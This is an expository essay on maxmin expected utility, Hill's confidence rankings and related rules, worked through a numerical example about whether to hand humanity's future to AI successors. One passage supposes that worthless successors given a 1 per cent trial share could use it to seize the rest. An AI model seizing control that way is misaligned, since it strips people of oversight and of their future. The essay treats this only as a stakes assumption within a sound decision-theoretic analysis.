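# Confidence-Ranked Sets of Probabilities and the Problem of Extreme Priors in Decisions About AI Successors

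## Why can one extreme prior decide the matter under maxmin?

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between options when the evidence does not justify any single assignment of probabilities. A person who follows it considers several assignments, calculates each option's expected utility under each of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists proposed the rule in the 1980s to explain a persistent pattern in how people bet. It also bears on whether humanity should ever hand its future to artificial intelligences that would succeed it. Opinions about such successors range from enthusiasm to the conviction that they would be machines with no inner life. Because maxmin judges each option by its lowest expected utility, the most pessimistic opinion a decision maker admits can settle the choice alone.

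### From one probability to a set of them

Decision theory ordinarily begins with a list of possible states of the world and a probability for each. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To find an option's expected utility, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the products. A bet that yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 30. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential defence of maximising expected utility in 1954. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms behaves as though they had one probability function over the states, called a prior, and maximised expected utility by it. However little a person knows about an event, their bets on it should therefore reveal a probability for it.

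Seven years later, Daniel Ellsberg published a counterexample in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. It uses two urns, each with 100 balls, all of them red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. The other may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they prefer the known urn for black too. No prior fits both preferences, because the first implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, the second implies the same of black, and the two probabilities have to add up to one. Savage also made these choices, although they violate his axioms.

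How common the pattern is remains disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which it was less common than theorists had assumed, and a proposal that people avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them. But the case against a single prior does not depend on how many people show the pattern. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Someone who considers heads and tails equally likely and treats the tosses as independent must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that a million tosses will bring between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, which is more confidence than is justified when they know nothing about the coin.

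One repair is to keep every probability function that the evidence leaves open. For the coin, that means every function that gives heads a probability between 0 and 1. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a collection a credal set, meaning the priors that a decision maker treats as admissible when the evidence singles out none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one prior. Levi says that refusing to name a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that a precise figure would be arbitrary, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

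### The maxmin rule

A committee that disagrees still needs some way to choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supplied what became the best-known one; the journal version followed in 1989. They value an option *f* by its lowest expected utility across the credal set *C*:

V(*f*) = min over all *P* in *C* of E_P[u(*f*)]

u gives the utility of each outcome, and E_P is the expectation under the prior *P*. The decision maker takes the option with the highest V. In Ellsberg's case, with the prize worth 100, a bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 50 under every prior. A bet on red from the unknown urn is worth 0 under the prior on which it contains no red balls, and a bet on black is worth 0 under the opposite prior. So a maxmin chooser prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do, although a different prior determines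 the unknown urn's value in each case.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that a person's preferences follow this formula exactly when they satisfy a handful of axioms, all but two of them familiar from ordinary expected utility. The first of the two, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses the preference between them. The standard axiom requires this of mixtures with any third option, which does not account for hedging. The second, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as well as either. This is appealing in the case of the unknown urn, where bets on red and on black both have a minimum of 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back gives an even chance of the prize whatever the urn contains, and that chance is worth 50.

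The credal set in the theorem is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. Unless a person is indifferent between all options, only one such set fits their preferences. On this reading, *C* describes how cautiously someone already chooses, so it makes little sense to object that it contains a strange prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow a second reading, in which a person starts with *C*, the set of probability distributions that might be correct, and uses it to choose. Anyone who collects opinions about AI and then applies maxmin to them is using *C* in the second way, and needs a reason for including each opinion.

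### The dispute over AI successors

Some people would welcome AI succeeding humanity. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. He discussed the idea again, including whether the AI would need to be sentient, in Robert Wright's recorded conversation *AI After Us* (2026). Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay in which Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, likens AIs to children and sees nothing sacred in human DNA.

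Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected at Faggella's symposium that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which reported Carson's remarks, calls for a new humanism before the "successionists" win. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) gives a reason to be suspicious of successionism: doctrines that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable are likely to spread whether or not they are true, because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks.

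A further worry is whether the successors would be worth creating. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) defends artificial successors as a fallback in case humanity faces extinction anyway, and asks that they be at least sentient or rational. Alexandre Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), doubts that rationality would be enough. Erler imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer, and asks how much value such a world would contain. Erler suggests that few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even an extraordinarily skilled one. Erler also thinks that a powerful AI relentlessly pursuing a badly specified goal would be unlikely to make a satisfactory successor.

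Successors are worthwhile if they are conscious and their aims make their future valuable. Let *p* be the probability that they would be worthwhile. Because experts disagree about whether machines can be conscious at all, a credal set is a good way to represent *p*.

### The handover example

A small example with illustrative numbers shows what maxmin does with such a set. Handing over yields a utility of 100 if the successors are worthwhile and 0 if they are not, while keeping human control yields 40 for sure. If *p* is the probability that the successors are worthwhile, handing over has an expected utility of 100*p*, so it is better exactly when *p* exceeds 0.4.

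Suppose that the decision maker's best estimate is *p* = 0.7. On that figure alone, handing over is worth 70 and human control is worth 40. But suppose the evidence is too poor to support a single figure, so the decision maker admits every value from 0.02 to 0.98. The value 0.02 represents the view that the successors would almost certainly feel nothing or pursue nothing worth having. It is an extreme prior because it lies at the edge of the set and has few defenders or little evidence behind it. Under maxmin, handing over is now worth only 2, while human control is still worth 40 and so ranks far higher.

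The other priors don't affect that value of 2. Suppose ninety-nine advisers put *p* at 0.7 and one puts it at 0.02. If the decision maker averages their estimates, *p* is about 0.69 and handing over is worth 69. If the decision maker instead admits all their estimates, along with every value in between, and applies maxmin, handing over is worth 2. It would still be worth 2 if the ninety-nine raised their estimate to 0.95, or if they were removed altogether. Removing only the adviser who said 0.02 would shrink the set to the single value 0.7, which would make handing over worth 70 again and reverse the decision.

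### Why the edge of the set decides

No choice of payoffs would cure this, because it follows from the way expected utility depends on probabilities. Expected utility is a sum in which each probability appears once, multiplied by a fixed utility, so it is linear in the probabilities. Take two priors *P* and *Q*, and let *R* be a weighted average of them, with weight *w* on *P*. Then

E_R[u(*f*)] = *w* E_P[u(*f*)] + (1 − *w*) E_Q[u(*f*)]

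If *R* is an average of *P* and *Q*, it never gives an option a lower expected utility than both of them do, because an average of two numbers cannot be less than the smaller one. When the list of states is finite, every member of a closed convex set is an average of the set's extreme points, or corners, which are the members that are not averages of other members. So some corner always attains the minimum expected utility, and adding or removing priors in the interior doesn't change it.

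With only two states, worthwhile and not, a prior is a single number *p*, the probability that the successors are worthwhile, and a closed convex set of priors is an interval whose corners are its two ends. The handover's expected utility rises with *p*, so its minimum is at the lower end. An option that did better when the successors were worthless would have its minimum at the upper end, so the most optimistic view of AI would determine its value.

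| Admitted values of *p* | Lowest expected utility of handing over | Keeping control | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.98 | 2 | 40 | Keep control |
| 0.02 to 0.70 | 2 | 40 | Keep control |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 2 | 40 | Keep control |
| 0.39 to 0.98 | 39 | 40 | Keep control |
| 0.45 to 0.98 | 45 | 40 | Hand over |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 45 | 40 | Hand over |

Raising the lower bound from 0.02 to 0.45 reverses the decision. Lowering the upper bound from 0.98 to 0.05 leaves the original decision unchanged, although it turns a decision maker who is open to almost anything into one who is nearly sure that the successors would be worthless. Moving the best estimate within the interval doesn't change the decision either.

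Maxmin can favour the handover despite a low bound if worthwhile successors would be valuable enough. With the bound at 0.02, they would have to be worth more than 2,000, compared with 40 for human control. At the best estimate, a value above about 57 would be enough. If the set included *p* = 0, no value would be large enough.

Human control has a utility of 40 in both states, so maxmin favours the handover only if 100*p* exceeds 40 on every admitted prior. A single prior with *p* below 0.4 therefore blocks the handover, however many others favour it. This asymmetry depends on the assumption that human control is safe. Suppose that the decision maker also admits a prior on which people left in charge almost surely destroy themselves, so that human control has an expected utility of 1 (and that *p* is still at least 0.02 on this prior). Maxmin now favours the handover, because its minimum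 expected utility is 2 and that of human control is 1. Two extreme priors, one about machines and one about people, determine this result, and the best estimate again has no effect.

### Deliberate caution, or rule by the least supported view

A defender of maxmin can accept all of this arithmetic. Gilboa and Schmeidler have in mind a person who dislikes uncertainty and has too little information to form a prior. They cite the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 thought it generally reasonable to guard against the worst case when a prior does not exist or is unknown. Whichever admitted prior is correct, keeping control has an expected utility of 40, whereas handing over guarantees an expected utility of only 2. That difference is a serious consideration when nobody could undo the handover. The caution also has limits, since a maxmin chooser would hand over control once the evidence had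 ruled out the low values of *p*, whereas someone who judged options by their worst possible outcome would value the handover at 0 however good the evidence became.

*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) describes two patients who, in the doctor's best judgement, each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. One patient's tests all agree, while the other's conflict. Expected utility with a single prior requires the same recommendation for both. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more careful with the patient whose tests conflict. If it would not, the decision can properly depend on the quality of the evidence as well as on the best estimate.

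Maxmin can also be defended on the ground that someone has to choose even when the priors disagree. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every prior in the set, and subjectively rational if it has the highest minimum. On the wide set, neither option is objectively rational, because the prior 0.7 favours handing over control and the prior 0.02 favours keeping it. The choice therefore has to depend on some attitude to uncertainty, and caution is a respectable one. This makes maxmin a permissible way to choose, but it doesn't show that a less cautious person would be making a mistake.

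The objection to maxmin is that any prior in the set can decide the matter, however little support it has. A value with one defender can fix the worth of the handover even when ninety-nine people defend another. Excluding poorly supported values solves this problem for the hundred advisers, because only one of them holds a figure below 0.7, but not for the wide set from 0.02 to 0.98. If the decision maker removes 0.02 from that set, the next lowest value takes its place, and the verdict stays the same until every value up to and including 0.4 is gone. Many of those values are not fringe views. A person who puts *p* at 0.35 thinks the successors have about one chance in three of being worthwhile, which is hardly eccentric given how little anyone knows. Maxmin would allow the handover only if the decision maker declared all such people unreasonable.

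Hill traces the difficulty to the use of a single credal set. A decision maker with one such set is fully confident of whatever all its priors agree on and has no confidence in anything else. In the handover example, the decision maker is fully confident that *p* is at least 0.02 but has no confidence that *p* exceeds 0.4, even if most of the evidence supports the second judgement and only one prior in the set conflicts with it. A single set cannot represent a belief that someone holds fairly firmly but would not stake everything on. Hill therefore replaces it with a nested family of sets, in which larger sets represent judgements held with more confidence.

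## How do nested sets of probabilities tie caution to stakes?

To make a decision using a nested family of probability sets, a person needs a rule for choosing which set to use. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, bases that choice on the stakes, on the principle that the higher they are, the more confidence a person needs in a probability judgement before relying on it. In one of Hill's examples, an investor backs a young drug company because he thinks its controversial new vaccine will probably succeed, but he will not let his daughter take it. He may hold the same opinion about the vaccine in both decisions, and be confident enough in it to risk his money but not his daughter's health.

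### The governor's two decisions

In Hill's main case, a regional governor must decide whether to permit a factory near a district that grows maize. The factory's gases would damage the crop if they reached it, so he asks meteorologists how likely that is. They disagree widely, but he thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their opinions fairly. At that probability the benefits outweigh the risk, and he approves the factory. The project then falls through, and he receives a proposal to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen could reach the ordinary maize, and the experts assure him that this is as likely as the gases reaching the crop, because it depends on the same weather. But both the benefits and the possible harm are about a thousand times larger, and the governor is reluctant to approve the proposal.

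Expected utility gives him no reason for reluctance. Suppose a project has probability *q* of going wrong and causing a harm *h*, and otherwise brings a benefit *b*. Its expected utility is (1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*. Multiplying *b* and *h* by a thousand multiplies the total by a thousand, which cannot turn a gain into a loss. Dread of a large loss cannot explain the reluctance either, because the governor's utilities already include it. Hill answers that the governor's beliefs are the same in both cases, though he may seem to be letting his fears alter them, which orthodox decision theory forbids. In both cases he thinks the probability of things going wrong is at most 1 in 100,000, but he is only moderately sure of it, which is sure enough to risk a few poor harvests but not to risk spreading modified genes through the ordinary crop.

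A second version of the case replaces the weather with an urn and adds numbers. The urn holds a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers, who could not count the balls, estimate that at most ten are red. The governor can take a small bet or a large one, and for simplicity his utility is linear in money.

| Bet | If blue | If red | Lowest expected value, up to 10,000 red balls | Lowest expected value, up to ten red balls |
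|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | +$9,989.90 |
| Large | +$10 million | −$1 billion | −$100,000 | +$9,989,900 |

A governor who follows maxmin uses the same credal set for both bets. He must refuse both if the set allows for 10,000 red balls, and accept both if it stops at ten. Hill's governor accepts the small bet because the advisers are probably right, but refuses the large one because they have not counted the balls and a billion dollars is a lot to risk on their judgment.

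In the later *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill derives the maxim from the more general principle that tools should suit the task. It would be pedantic to demand near-certainty before a trivial choice, and irresponsible to stake many lives on a hunch when there is an alternative. The principle is plausible, but it doesn't determine how much confidence a given choice requires.

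### What a confidence ranking contains

Hill calls the nested family a confidence ranking. Its members are closed, convex sets of priors, and of any two, one contains the other. A person holds a probability judgement, such as "*p* is at least 0.3", at a given level of confidence if the judgement is true under every prior in the set for that level.

Larger sets go with more confidence, even though a wide range of probabilities usually suggests ignorance. The confidence is in the judgements that hold on every prior in the set. Only weak judgements hold on every prior in a large set, and people can be very sure of weak judgements. Someone who knows little about AI successors can still be very sure that *p*, the probability that they would be worthwhile, is between 0.02 and 0.98.

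In the handover example, the ranking has three wider sets around the best estimate of 0.7. A handover requires the last judgement in the table.

| Judgement | Narrow set (0.5 to 0.8) | Middle set (0.3 to 0.9) | Wide set (0.02 to 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is at least 0.02 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| *p* is at least 0.3 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| *p* exceeds 0.4 | Holds | Fails | Fails |

This decision maker believes that *p* exceeds 0.4, but with less confidence than they believe that it is at least 0.3.

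Hill extends the comparison of a credal set to a committee by giving the committee a hierarchy of nested circles. The smallest contains the leading scientists, the next all full professors, the next all active researchers, and the largest the whole scientific community. If the leading scientists are unanimous on a judgement, the community accepts it, though perhaps with limited confidence, and if every member agrees, the community accepts it with high confidence. A lone dissenter in the outermost circle can therefore lower confidence in a judgement without removing it altogether.

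Two further properties of a ranking are useful for the theory. A ranking is centred if one of its sets contains only one prior, which is then the best estimate. Hill treats this as optional, because some people could not name a single figure even if pressed. A ranking is continuous if its sets grow without jumps, such as a jump from an interval of 0.3 to 0.7 at one level of confidence to an interval of 0.1 to 0.9 at the next. The handover example has jumps to keep the arithmetic short.

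A confidence ranking only orders the sets, without assigning a number to the confidence each one represents. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, by contrast, had earlier graded priors with a numerical measure of reliability. An adviser who helps build a confidence ranking therefore has to answer questions such as "Are you surer that *p* exceeds 0.3 than that it exceeds 0.5?", but doesn't have to say how much surer.

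### From the stakes to a set

To apply the maxim, a decision maker needs a measure of stakes. Hill uses the worst consequence an option could have, on the ground that the worse it is, the more a person stands to lose by choosing that option. If *f* is an option, its stakes are

σ(*f*) = −u(worst consequence of *f*)

The minus sign makes the stakes rise as the worst consequence gets worse. A function *D*, the cautiousness coefficient, then assigns a set in the ranking to each level of stakes, and never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. The decision maker values the option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

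V(*f*) = min over all *P* in *D*(σ(*f*)) of E_P[u(*f*)]

This is the maxmin rule with *D*(σ(*f*)) in place of the fixed credal set *C*. As the stakes rise, the decision maker stops relying on the judgements they are less sure of, and so arrives at a lower value.

In Hill's engineering example, an analyst has test data on a component that might fail under extreme conditions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of failure runs from 0.0002 to 0.0005, and the 99 per cent interval from 0.00005 to 0.00065. Intervals like these form a confidence ranking because each wider interval contains the narrower ones. For a nuclear reactor, the analyst might use the still wider 99.9 per cent interval, while for a smelting plant, where a failure would do less harm, the 95 per cent interval might be enough. The analyst could then choose different technologies for the two plants based on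 the same data and the same beliefs about the component.

Hill recommends a family of rules and studies this one as a concrete example. Some of the others measure the stakes differently. Others, such as those in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), leave a preference undecided when confidence does not match the stakes.

### The full handover and a 1 per cent trial

Hill's cases concern crops, medicine and the climate, but the rule applies unchanged to the handover example. Let *D* assign the narrow set to options whose worst outcome is at least 30, the middle set to those whose worst outcome is at least 10 but below 30, and the wide set to the rest. Keeping control is worth 40 on any set. The full handover could yield 0, so *D* assigns it the wide set. The handover is then worth 2, as under maxmin, and the decision maker keeps control.

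Suppose that people could run a trial in which they hand over 1 per cent of the future and keep the rest. The part they keep contributes 39.6. The part they hand over contributes 1 if the successors are worthwhile and 0 if they are not, so the trial yields 40.6 or 39.6. Under maxmin with the wide set, the trial is worth 39.6 + 0.02, or 39.62. This is less than the 40 from keeping everything, so the decision maker refuses. The confidence rule uses only the narrow set here, because the worst outcome is 39.6. The lowest *p* in that set is 0.5, so the trial is worth 39.6 + 0.5, or 40.1, and the decision maker accepts.

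| Share handed over | If worthwhile | If not | Value at best estimate | Value under maxmin | Set used by the confidence rule | Value under the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 40.6 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 39.62 | Narrow | 40.1 |
| 50 per cent | 70 | 20 | 55 | 21 | Middle | 35 |
| 100 per cent | 100 | 0 | 70 | 2 | Wide | 2 |

A maxmin chooser rejects a trial of any size. If *x* is the share handed over, the expected utility is 40(1 − *x*) + 100*xp*, which equals 40 + *x*(100*p* − 40). At *p* = 0.02 this is 40 − 38*x*, which is below 40 for any *x* above 0. The maxmin chooser therefore gives up a possible gain of 0.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4, although their best estimate makes the gain more than twice as likely as the loss. Under the confidence rule, *p* = 0.02 still belongs to the ranking and determines the value of the full handover, but it does not affect the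 value of the trial because so little is at risk.

The trial passes only because the narrow set excludes every value of *p* up to 0.4. If that set began at 0.35, the trial would be worth 39.95, and the confidence rule would reject it too. So a confidence ranking permits the trial only if the decision maker is at least somewhat confident that *p* exceeds 0.4.

A more serious assumption is that a failed trial loses no more than the 1 per cent given to the successors. If worthless successors could use that share to seize the rest, the trial's worst outcome would be 0 and *D* would assign it the wide set. With outcomes of 40.6 and 0, its value would be about 0.8, and the decision maker would refuse it. A small trial is therefore a low-stakes choice only if people can contain it.

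### The axiom that changes

The trial is a mixture, in the sense used in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, of 1 per cent of the handover and 99 per cent of a sure 40. Mixing human control with a sure 40 in the same proportions leaves it at 40. Under certainty-independence, or C-independence, mixing two options with the same sure outcome in the same proportions never reverses a preference, so anyone who prefers human control to the full handover must also prefer it to the trial. No maxmin chooser can therefore refuse the handover and accept the trial, so the fault doesn't lie in a poor choice of credal set.

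Under the maxim, C-independence is too strong, because mixing an option with a sure outcome can change the stakes. Hill replaces it with S-independence, where the S stands for "stakes-corrected". Suppose someone compares an option *f* with a sure outcome *c*, then mixes both, in the same proportions, with another sure outcome *d*.

- If *d* is at least as good as the worst consequence of *f*, the mixing does not raise the stakes. If *f* was at least as good as *c* before, it must still be at least as good afterwards.
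- If *d* is no better than the worst consequence of *f*, the mixing does not lower the stakes. If *f* was no better than *c* before, it must still be no better afterwards.

Under S-independence, a person may drop a risky option as the stakes rise and take it up as they fall, but may not do the reverse. Hill illustrates this with a bet that loses $1,000 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise, and a sure loss of $250. Mixing 5 per cent of each with 95 per cent of $0 reduces the bet's possible loss to $50 and the sure loss to $12.50. Suppose that a person is moderately confident that the event has a probability of at most 0.2, and highly confident only that it has a probability of at most 0.4. With $50 at risk they use the first figure, so the bet's worst expected loss is $10 and they take it. With $1,000 at risk they use the second, so the worst expected loss is $400 and they accept the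 sure loss of $250 instead. S-independence allows this pair of choices, which C-independence forbids. But S-independence does forbid taking the bet when $1,000 is at risk and refusing it when only $50 is. That seems right, since someone who trusts a judgement enough to risk $1,000 on it has no reason to distrust it over $50.

Two of the other maxmin axioms need smaller repairs. One is monotonicity, which requires that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Hill restates it as a comparison at equal stakes, but ordinary monotonicity still follows from the axioms together. If *f* is at least as good as *g* in every state, then *f*'s worst consequence is no worse than *g*'s, so *D* assigns *f* a set no larger than the one for *g*. The minimum for *f* therefore cannot be lower than the minimum for *g*, so making caution depend on the stakes never leads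 a person to prefer an option that does worse in every state.

Hill also limits uncertainty aversion, the axiom that a mixture of equally good options is at least as good as each of them, to options with equal stakes. Suppose one bet wins $400 if an event occurs and loses $100 if it does not, and another wins $50 or loses $25 on the same event. Suppose also that the lowest admitted probability of the event is one quarter at the stakes of the first bet and two thirds at the lower stakes of the second. Both bets are then worth $25. A mixture of three quarters of the first and one quarter of the second wins $312.50 or loses $81.25. If the lowest probability at those stakes is still one quarter, the mixture is worth only about $17. The standard axiom rules this out, but its appeal comes from hedging, and mixing these two bets provides no hedge because they win and lose together.

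Hill's Theorem 1 covers anyone who is not indifferent between all options. It shows that their preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and these axioms if and only if some utility function, continuous confidence ranking and cautiousness coefficient reproduce those preferences through the formula for V. The ranking is unique, and fixing the zero and unit of utility makes the utilities and *D* unique too. The ranking is centred exactly when the person also satisfies the full independence axiom of expected utility at low enough stakes. At those stakes, such a person maximises expected utility using their best estimate.

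The proof first considers options with the same worst consequence, and so the same stakes. Among these, the axioms give preferences the maxmin form, with one set of priors for that level of stakes. Under S-independence, lowering the stakes never makes an option look worse compared with a sure outcome. Every option's minimum expected utility is therefore at least as high over the low-stakes set as over the high-stakes set, which requires the low-stakes set to lie inside the high-stakes set. If C-independence also holds, every level has the same set, and the rule reduces to maxmin.

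The theorem also requires *D* to use every set in the ranking at some level of stakes. The handover example is simpler, since its sets have jumps between them and it doesn't use the best estimate alone at any level of stakes. A smoother version gives the same verdicts. Suppose the lowest admitted *p* falls steadily from 0.7, for options that cannot yield less than 40, to 0.02, for options that could yield 0. The trial is then worth about 40.29 and the full handover is still worth 2.

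### Separating what people believe from how cautious they are

Two people may disagree about a risky choice because their beliefs differ or because one is more cautious. If both use maxmin and have the same utilities, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first person's credal set contains the second's. A large set may therefore reflect weak evidence, a cautious temperament or both, and nothing in the model separates these causes.

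A confidence ranking separates a person's beliefs from their caution. Hill describes Ann and Bob, who have the same ranking and are each considering a bet that pays $1 billion if the next ball from an unfamiliar urn is black. At those stakes, Ann uses the set on which the probability of black runs from 0 to 1, while Bob uses the set from 0.25 to 0.75. If their utility is linear in money, the bet is worth nothing to Ann and $250 million to Bob. Ann also believes that the probability is at least 0.25, since the smaller set is in her ranking too, but she won't rely on that belief with so much at stake.

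Hill's Theorem 2 makes this general. It compares two people with the same utilities and the same confidence ranking, and shows that three conditions are equivalent:

1. Whenever the first person prefers an option to a sure outcome at some level of stakes and at every lower level, so does the second.
2. Whenever the first person prefers an option to a sure outcome, so does the second.
3. At every level of stakes, the first person's *D* selects a set that contains the set selected by the second person's *D*.

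Under the second condition, economists would ordinarily say that the first person is more averse to ambiguity. By the theorem, that difference lies entirely in *D*, so the ranking can represent belief alone. An observer could in principle recover the ranking from choices. As the stakes rise, people give up their preferences for risky options one by one, and two people with the same utilities and ranking do so in the same order, though perhaps at different stakes.

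The distinction matters in the dispute over AI successors. A regulator might use the example's *D*, while an enthusiast with the same ranking relies on the narrow set whatever the stakes. The regulator values the full handover at 2 and keeps control, while the enthusiast values it at 50 and hands over. More evidence about machine consciousness might one day lead them to agree, but neither has misread the evidence they share. They disagree about how sure anyone should be before staking the future on a judgement. A maxmin model would give the regulator the set 0.02 to 0.98 and the enthusiast the set 0.5 to 0.8, and nobody could tell from those sets that their beliefs are the same.

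Hill concludes that experts should supply the confidence ranking and policy makers should set the cautiousness coefficient. With a single credal set, experts cannot avoid doing part of the policy makers' work. An expert who reports an interval has to weigh the usefulness of a narrow one against the risk of being wrong, and the right balance depends partly on what the interval is for. Experts cannot solve this problem by reporting every prior that the evidence does not strictly exclude, because that set can be far too large to be useful. After a million draws from an urn, half of them black, the evidence strictly excludes only the two priors on which every ball is black or every ball is white.

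The division of labour depends on experts who can rank their judgements without thinking about the decision. An expert who dreads a handover could still widen the sets, and this might be hard to show. But policy makers can at least ask the two questions separately, which they could not do with a single set.

### Whether a bookmaker could exploit the rule

Accepting different odds on the same event depending on the size of the bet may seem risky, because a bookmaker might combine large and small bets into a package that loses the bettor money whatever happens, known as a Dutch book. Dutch book arguments are a traditional defence of the single prior. Suppose a person is equally willing to buy or sell, for $*qS*, a bet that pays $*S* if an event occurs and nothing otherwise. By the classical theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against this person if and only if their values of *q* for different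 events obey the laws of probability.

Hill points out that the argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the most someone would pay for a bet equals the least they would sell it for. The second, stakes-independence, is that *q* does not vary with *S*. Reason does not obviously require either. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white ones. A sensible person might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and refuse to sell that bet for less than $800,000. The same person might pay much more than ten cents when the prize is $1.

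Hill then works out what follows from dropping each assumption while keeping two modest conditions. The first is that people will always pay at least a gamble's lowest possible payoff for it. The second is that if they will buy each of two gambles at given stakes, they will buy the combination at those stakes for a matching price.

| Further assumptions about prices | What the prices correspond to | Open to a Dutch book? |
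|---|---|---|
| Buying and selling prices coincide, and *q* is the same at all stakes | A single prior | No |
| *q* is the same at all stakes | A fixed set of priors | No |
| A *q* acceptable at high stakes is acceptable at lower stakes | A confidence ranking and a cautiousness coefficient | No |

The person in the last row is safe from a certain loss because the sets are nested and so share at least one prior. Under that prior, the person never pays more for a bet than its expected payoff and never sells one for less. Their bets together therefore have an expected gain of at least zero, which would be impossible if they were certain to lose.

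Under the handover ranking, someone betting on whether the successors would be worthwhile will pay up to 50 cents per dollar of prize when little is at stake, and will sell for 80 cents or more. At the highest stakes, they will pay at most 2 cents and sell for 98 cents or more. A bookmaker can't make a certain profit by selling them a bet and buying it back for less, because they never pay more than 50 cents or sell for less than 80, whatever the sizes of the bets.

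In this result Hill measures the stakes by the largest sum that could change hands, rather than by the worst consequence as in the 2013 rule. The shared-prior argument works for either measure if utility is linear in money and the person judges each bet on its own against doing nothing. So the rule's dependence on stakes does not by itself expose anyone to a sure loss (a Dutch book). This answers one charge of irrationality, but a person who avoids sure losses can still choose badly.

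Other objections concern choices made in sequence. A theory that accommodates Ellsberg's urns has to give up either the independence axiom or the requirement that people can always compare two options, and critics argue that either concession leads to trouble when one decision follows another. Confidence rules share this difficulty with maxmin. Hill thinks the single prior's failures under severe uncertainty matter more, but this is a judgement about priorities and doesn't refute the critics. Still, the sequential arguments give someone who already accepts a fixed set of priors no reason to reject confidence rules. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) therefore reduces the disagreement between the two approaches to whether rationality requires stakes-independence.

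Experiments cannot settle that, but they show that people often violate the assumption. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) summarises several. In the most direct one, Baillon and Placido (2019) found that aversion to ambiguity changes as people become better off overall, and that it tends to decrease. Hill's rule leads to the same pattern, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome improves the worst one and so may call for a smaller set. Some of the other experiments found that attitudes to ambiguity vary with the amount of money at stake, and others found violations of forms of certainty-independence.

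Ozbek notes that these findings may have more than one cause, and they do not support Hill's measure of stakes over other measures. In Ozbek's model, the set of priors depends on an option's certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that the person considers exactly as good as the option. Two options of equal value therefore share a set of priors, even if only one could end in disaster. Hill's rule would judge the dangerous option by a set at least as large as the other option's, and usually larger. Ozbek's sets also need not be nested, and they can grow or shrink as the certainty equivalent rises.

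## Can an extreme prior be weakened in other ways?

Hill and Ozbek reduce the influence of an extreme prior by letting the set of priors change with the option. A decision maker can instead exclude the prior permanently, or keep it but discount it relative to better supported priors. Philosophers and economists have proposed rules of both kinds. In the handover example, the rules differ in how weak the support for *p* = 0.02 must be before that prior stops blocking the handover, and in whether that threshold depends on the size of the decision.

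### Excluding unreliable priors

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed exclusion in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). In their main example, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows a great deal about the players in the first match and expects it to be so even that chance will decide it. She has never heard of the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is excellent and the other an amateur, but not which is which. If pressed, she would give each player in all three matches a one-half probability of winning. Yet she might well bet on the first match and decline the same bet on the other two, because she has good information to support that probability only in the first.

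Sahlin and the psychologist Robert Goldsmith had found a similar pattern in experiments. They asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events, rate the reliability of each estimate, and then choose between lottery tickets that paid out on those events. People tended to prefer the ticket whose probability they thought more reliable, except when the probabilities were fairly low. This exception is hard to explain with any rule that ranks options only by their lowest expected utility, since such a rule favours the more reliable ticket at low probabilities too.

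Gärdenfors and Sahlin give each prior *P* a degree of epistemic reliability, ρ(*P*), which reflects the quantity and quality of the information behind it. The decision maker sets a threshold ρ₀, drops every prior below it, and applies maxmin to the rest:

V(*f*) = min over all *P* with ρ(*P*) ≥ ρ₀ of E_P[u(*f*)]

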